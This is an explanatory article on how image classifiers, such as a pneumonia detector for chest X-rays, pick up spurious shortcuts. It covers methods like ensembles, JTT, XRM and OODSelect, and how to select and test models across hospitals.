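An ensemble averages the outputs of several models. If the models rely on different spurious features, their errors can partly cancel. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) studied a related method that averages the weights of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. The averaged model often gave the right answer when both original models were wrong.

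Suppose two models classify an image of a cow standing on sand beside a stable. Both give "cow" a score of 1 from its shape. The first also gives "camel" 1.5 because of the sand, and the second gives "horse" 1.5 because of the stable. Each model is wrong, but averaging their scores gives the correct answer, with 1 for "cow" and 0.75 each for "camel" and "horse". Using more spurious features makes the combined model more robust here because each feature has less influence.

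Averaging two wrong models can give the right answer only when there are at least three classes. In a two-class task such as detecting pneumonia, if both models score the wrong answer higher, so does their average. An ensemble can still help when its members disagree. Suppose each of ten models gives the correct diagnosis a score of 1 from the core features, plus or minus 1.5 from its own shortcut, and each shortcut is independently right half the time in a new hospital. A single model is wrong on half of the scans, because its total is negative whenever its shortcut misleads. The average of all ten is wrong only when at least nine shortcuts mislead, which happens on about 1.1% of scans (11/1,024).

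If a new scanner reverses the shortcuts of all ten models in an ensemble together, their average prediction is as wrong as each model's. Networks trained the same way on the same data will probably learn similar shortcuts, so the ensemble's members need to differ in their pretraining, data or design. A developer with data from several hospitals could train one model on each hospital's data, although cues common to all the hospitals would remain.

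### Redundant shortcuts and hard core features

Errors are much less useful for finding examples that conflict with a shortcut when the model can rely on several shortcuts. Suppose a model takes a majority vote among three independent shortcuts, each of which matches the label in 95% of examples. When one shortcut fails, the other two usually still give the right answer. Of 1,000 examples, 50 conflict with the first shortcut, but the model misclassifies only about five of these. JTT with λ = 20 would raise the 50 examples' share of the total training weight from 5% to only 12.5%, compared with 42% in the example with one shortcut.

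The MNIST example is an extreme case. Each faint pixel agrees with the label on only 55% of images, but the pixels' majority vote is wrong on only about two in 1,000. Even on those images, nearly half of the pixels are right. Giving the errors 20 times the weight would therefore lower each pixel's agreement with the label only to about 54.8%. JTT would leave this shortcut almost intact, and a higher learning rate would be limited by the same shortage of errors.

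Sorting by loss, as EVaLS does, preserves more information. Under the additive rule from *Peel, Don't Whack*, and ignoring the core feature, an example on which one of the three shortcuts fails has a loss of about 0.05. This is about 350 times the loss when none fails, even though the model classifies both examples correctly. That may help explain why EVaLS worked with two shortcuts, but neither UrbanCars nor the test with coloured pictures has more than two. Barsbey and colleagues leave multiple shortcuts to future work. The Whac-A-Mole effect described earlier could also still occur when groups are inferred.

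Generative classifiers do not generally protect against many weak cues either. By Bayes' rule, a perfect model of p(x | y), combined with the class frequencies, gives the same p(y | x) as a perfect discriminative classifier, so both use all the evidence from spurious features. The benefit of generative classifiers comes from what imperfect models learn from limited data.

When the core feature is hard to learn, the model also makes mistakes where the shortcut is right. In the formula of Garg and colleagues, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.2 lowers the share of errors that conflict with the shortcut from 72% to 17%. Pneumonia is likely to have this problem, since many of a network's errors will be scans with faint or ambiguous signs. Upweighting those scans may help the model recognise them, but it does not target the hospital's signature.

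### What the methods assume about the shortcut

Pezeshki and colleagues show how these results fit with the impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues. They built four sets of coloured digits in which either shape or colour is the core feature. The first two sets in the table have identical pooled data, as do the last two. XRM supplied the domains for GroupDRO.

| Core feature | Shape matches label | Colour matches label | ERM | XRM | Core feature alone |
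|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM did well when shape was the core feature and badly when colour was, regardless of how strongly each feature correlated with the label. Colour is easier to learn than shape, and XRM treats the easier feature as spurious. Most benchmarks fit this assumption because their makers chose easy features, such as backgrounds and colours, as the shortcuts. The reported gains are real for such shortcuts, but they do not show that a method can identify which feature is spurious.

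| Method | Attribute labels for tuning | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | Yes | An early model's errors mostly conflict with the shortcut |
| EIIL | Yes, for its best results | The first model relies on the spurious feature |
| XRM | No | The feature that networks learn first is spurious |
| Logit adjustment (Tsirigotis and colleagues) | No | A simple classifier on pretrained features captures the spurious attribute |
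| EVaLS | No | High and low losses separate the groups |
| Evidential alignment | No | Uncertainty and class balance are enough to correct the last layer |
| Easy and hard branches | No | The shortcut is easier to learn than the exceptions |
| Generative classifiers | No | The core feature varies little within a class |
| Large learning rates | No, if the developer uses the highest stable rate | Confident errors come from the shortcut, not from wrong labels |
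| Pruning | No | Hard examples teach the shortcut more than they correct it |
| Ensembles | No | The models' shortcuts fail on different examples |

The assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features is plausible for chest X-rays when the diagnosis depends on a faint shadow, since networks can identify the hospital almost perfectly. It is riskier when the core feature is easy to see, such as an enlarged heart. XRM might then put typical enlarged hearts in one domain and unclear cases in the other, and GroupDRO would learn to rely less on heart size.

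A person can sometimes resolve this by inspecting the inferred groups. When Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to ordinary photographs, the twins correctly classified examples such as aeroplanes against blue skies and deer on green landscapes, and misclassified less typical ones. A viewer can tell that the sky is not part of the aeroplane. A radiologist could compare groups of scans in the same way, but might see no difference if the shortcut is a signature spread across the image.

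## Choosing and testing a model when the spurious features are unknown

Any training method produces many candidate models, one for each combination of settings, and developers usually keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. If those data come from the training hospitals, they contain the same spurious correlations, so this rule favours models that rely on shortcuts and can cancel the benefit of a good training method. A final test also favours such models if the shortcuts still work in the test data.

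### Four ways to select a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, that a method without a rule for selecting models is incomplete. The earlier two-hospital example shows how much the rule matters. One candidate model follows the marker, which matches the diagnosis in 80% of scans at hospital A and 90% at hospital B. The other follows the shadow, which matches in 75% at both. The marker model is more accurate at both hospitals, but the shadow model is far better at a new hospital where the marker matches in only 10% of scans.

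| Selection rule | Marker model | Shadow model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on pooled validation scans | 85% | 75% | Marker |
| Accuracy at a held-out hospital (A, then B) | 80%, 90% | 75%, 75% | Marker |
| Worst group, with the marker labelled | 0% | 75% | Shadow |
| Worst inferred group, if the first model follows the marker | 0% | 75% | Shadow |
| Worst inferred group, if the first model follows the shadow | 85% | 0% | Marker |

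Average accuracy is a reliable way to choose a model only if the new hospital has the same correlations as the old ones. Holding out a hospital helps only if the shortcut fails often enough in some training hospital to change the choice. Suppose the marker matches the label in 60% of scans at a third hospital. The marker model still has the higher average over the three held-out hospitals, at 76.7%, but its lowest score is 60%, so a developer who compares the lowest scores picks the shadow model.

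Selecting a model with attribute labels works here because someone listed the marker. When the list is incomplete, this method can favour a model that relies on an unlisted shortcut instead, as Ghaznavi and colleagues found. Rare groups may also have too few validation examples to measure the model's performance on them. Inferring the groups requires no list, but it depends on the assumption that the first model relied on the spurious feature rather than the core one.

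### How information about the test domain leaks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examine two ways that information about the test domain can affect benchmark results.

Most published results start from a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so a test domain of ordinary photographs is hardly new to it. Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning the whole network with retraining only its last layer, which relies more on the pretrained features and less on the training domains. Retraining the last layer was more accurate on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles (67.9% against 65.5%), but much less accurate on the sketches in PACS, which look little like ImageNet (45.9% against 77.1%). When they started from a network pretrained without labels, fine-tuning was more accurate on OfficeHome too (57.3%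 against 43.4%).

A method can therefore score well by preserving pretrained features, even if it learns little from the training domains. Yu and colleagues recommend comparing methods on networks pretrained without labels or trained from scratch. When they re-ranked ten methods under a revised protocol, RSC rose from seventh to second. Fishr fell from third to eighth with one network and to sixth with another. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, stayed first. With the second network, only about 0.2 points separated second place from sixth, so the middle ranks mean little.

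A developer who only wants an accurate model should still use the strongest pretrained network available. They should choose the test data more carefully, since a network pretrained on public X-ray collections may already have been trained on the scans in a public benchmark. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same problem with web-scale datasets, which cover so many domains that they may include the test domain.

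Information also leaks when researchers choose settings by their accuracy on the test domain. In one experiment on NICO++, doing so raised average accuracy by 1.26 points when each test domain had its own settings, and by 0.72 points when three domains shared the same settings. Testing on several domains therefore reduces the leak but does not remove it. Both gains are large, given that no method in DomainBed beat well-tuned ERM by more than 1%.

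### Accuracy on the line

On many benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. Researchers call this *accuracy on the line*, because the models lie close to a rising straight line on a graph of the two accuracies. The graph uses a probit scale, on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With Φ⁻¹ as the probit function, the condition is

|Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − a Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε for every model,

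where a is positive and ε is small. If this always held, ordinary validation accuracy would be a good guide to new hospitals, and spurious correlations would seem to do little harm. But the relation can also run the other way, as Teney, Lin and colleagues showed on several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (2023).

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pattern reflects the benchmarks more than the models. In the two-hospital example, the marker model beats the shadow model wherever the marker matches in more than 75% of scans. A benchmark made up of such hospitals rewards reliance on the marker, however different its scans look. Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark *misspecified* if it contains no shift that makes the spurious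 features harmful. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on these features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) gives a condition that is easier to apply. A reliable test should reverse the spurious correlation or make the spurious feature a much noisier signal. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case in which many X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A test on similar scans rewards a model for detecting the tube. A better test would include many untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

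### How OODSelect finds hidden failures

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a correlation which holds on average across all the test hospitals can still fail for many patients. Suppose three models score 75%, 85% and 95% on 700 scans from a new hospital, and 70%, 60% and 50% on another 300. Their overall accuracies are 73.5%, 77.5% and 81.5%, so the best model overall is the worst on those 300 scans.

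OODSelect, their algorithm, searches for such subsets without attribute labels:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the training domains. Measure each model's accuracy on familiar data, and record which shifted examples it classifies correctly.
2. Fix a subset size S and give each shifted example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise corr(familiar accuracy, weighted shifted accuracy) + λ(S − Σ s_j)². The first term is the correlation across models, on the probit scale. The second keeps the subset near the chosen size.
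4. Use 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to tune the search and the last 20% to measure the final correlation.
5. Repeat for other sizes and report the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. For the X-ray task, they used four public collections to train models to distinguish scans with any abnormal finding from scans without one, and the shifted data came from MIMIC. VLCS contains photographs of everyday objects from four sources, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera sites.

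| Shifted data | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, one source | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
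| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, one site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray result is the strongest. A subset of 50,000 of the 71,433 scans had a correlation of −0.83, so the rising trend over all the scans must come from a minority of them. One of the paper's graphs gives −0.60 for the subset of 55,000, but the exact value matters little given the result for 50,000. The evidence is weaker for PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17, because their rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few unusual models, stayed positive in the largest subsets.

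Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that the model that is best on average could be the worst on 6–75% of the new data (Jarvis, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets, where some correlations are only about −0.3. In such a subset, models that are better on average tend to do worse, but the best of them is not necessarily the worst there.

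Difficulty alone would produce a different pattern. Good and bad models alike fail on a scan that is too blurred to read, so such scans create no correlation with accuracy on familiar data. Salaudeen and colleagues tested this by selecting the examples that the most models misclassified. With 10,000 X-rays, the correlation was −0.37 for these hardest scans, −0.99 for OODSelect and 0.84 for a random selection. With 50,000, the correlations were 0.80, −0.83 and 0.85. The reversal was weaker but persisted when the models used to select the subset had different architectures from those used to test it.

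These checks do not fully rule out wrong labels as an alternative explanation. In a two-class task, a model that is right 90% of the time scores only 10% on scans with flipped labels, while a model that is right 70% of the time scores 30%. OODSelect would therefore tend to pick mislabelled scans. But if models were equally accurate on all scans, more than half of a subset would need flipped labels to reverse the trend. For the 55,000 X-rays, that would take more than 27,500 errors, or 38% of the whole MIMIC set, which is implausible. Label errors could still explain the reversal in a much smaller subset.

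Identifying the cause of a failure is harder than finding the failure. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, and in how often they showed support devices and certain pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs), but the share of X-rays without findings was almost the same. In Terra Incognita, the selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked language models to describe the subsets, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

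### Whether benchmarks agree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods and found that benchmarks often rank methods differently. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, and methods' scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated overall.

They propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To compare problems, they use

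K = log [P(labels of worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of worst group | ERM model)].

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut greatly improves predictions for the worst group. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where spurious correlations do not seem to be the main difficulty.

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, failed all three conditions. MultiNLI failed the third, but this result is uncertain because K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues used a language model for MultiNLI and an image network for most of the other benchmarks.

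Bell and colleagues found that GroupDRO, reweighting, resampling and CRT, which retrains the classifier on balanced data, did consistently well across benchmarks. They selected every model by worst-group validation accuracy, so the finding applies to developers who have group labels.

They also suggest computing K for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This rule gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets. But it averaged 71.8% over all eight, compared with 72.3% for always resampling, because it lost almost 8 points on MetaShift. A developer without a list of the shortcuts cannot compute K unless hospitals can serve as the groups.

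### What planted shortcuts leave out

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) designed *Spawrious*, the set of synthetic dog pictures used in the earlier tests, to include two kinds of spurious correlation. The pictures show four breeds and six backgrounds.

In the *one-to-one* design, each breed has its own background. In one version, 97% of bulldog images in one training domain and 87% in the other are set in the jungle, and the rest are set on a beach. At test time, bulldogs appear in the mountains, the setting of most dachshund images in training. The beach images are exceptions to the link between bulldogs and the jungle, and the change from 97% to 87% is a sign that this link is unstable.

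In the *many-to-many* design, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. In training, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis only in mountains and deserts. The test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. The background cannot reliably separate the two breeds in a pair, so the model has to learn something about the dogs, but in training it can always use the background to rule out the other pair. This relation holds without exception in both training domains, so comparing them gives no grounds for rejecting it.

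| Test accuracy | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 77.0% | 74.9% | 79.7% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 81.3% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 61.0% | 67.8% | 65.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 68.0% |

Every method scored 98–99% on new images from the training distribution, so validation accuracy was almost no help in predicting these differences. The best method also differed between versions, even though the breeds and backgrounds were the same.

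Spawrious varies only the background, and most other benchmarks also plant one or two visible shortcuts. Passing such tests is weak evidence of how a model handles many faint cues. Suppose a model uses a shadow that is right in 85% of scans and 20 independent cues that are each right in 55%. In the additive rule from *Peel, Don't Whack*, the shadow has a salience of 1.735 and each cue has 0.2. If a test reverses one cue on a scan where the shadow and the other cues are right, the margin is still about 5.3, so the model passes, and it would pass the same test for each of the 20 cues. If a new scanner reverses all the cues together, the margin is about −2.3 and the model is wrong.

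### A test procedure for the hospital model

1. Keep whole hospitals out of training. Use some to choose the model and its settings, and save others for a single final test. They should differ from the training hospitals in scanner, country and referral rules. A good result shows that the model works at those hospitals, but a few hospitals are a small sample. If the model passes at three randomly chosen hospitals, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar hospitals where it would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. After ten passes, the limit is still 26%. It does not apply to a kind of hospital that was not in the sample.

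2. Report results for each hospital separately, including the share of pneumonia cases that the model detects and the share of healthy patients that it clears. A pooled score can reward a model for recognising the hospital, and it can hide a site where the model fails. Good results at every site rule out this kind of failure, but each site's average can still hide a group of patients.

3. Search each held-out hospital's labelled scans for failing subsets. The models left over from tuning can serve for a rough version of OODSelect, preferably with several architectures. Salaudeen and colleagues needed about 600 to 1,000 models for stable correlations on two of their datasets, and with 50 models only ten would remain for the final check. A radiologist should look for wrong labels in any subset that turns up, and then for something the scans have in common. If the search finds nothing, the models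 may simply be too similar. When all of them rely on a shortcut to the same degree, no subset will reverse their order.

4. Apply stress edits to scans from the held-out hospitals, such as removing markers or changing the contrast and sharpness. Compare the change in the model's score with the change from harmless edits, and apply the edits together as well as one at a time. A stable score is evidence that the model does not depend on what the edits changed. A hospital signature that no edit reproduces remains untested.

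5. Monitor the model after deployment by having radiologists label a random sample of scans without seeing its output. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data are not a safe substitute. In *ODP Bench*, Yu et al. (2025) found that most of them work well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. Even labelled samples detect problems slowly. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, 1,000 scans include about 50 cases, and a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points. A fall to 70% could go unnoticed, so an uneventful month rules out only a large decline. A new scanner or referral rule should trigger a fresh test without waiting for the next sample.
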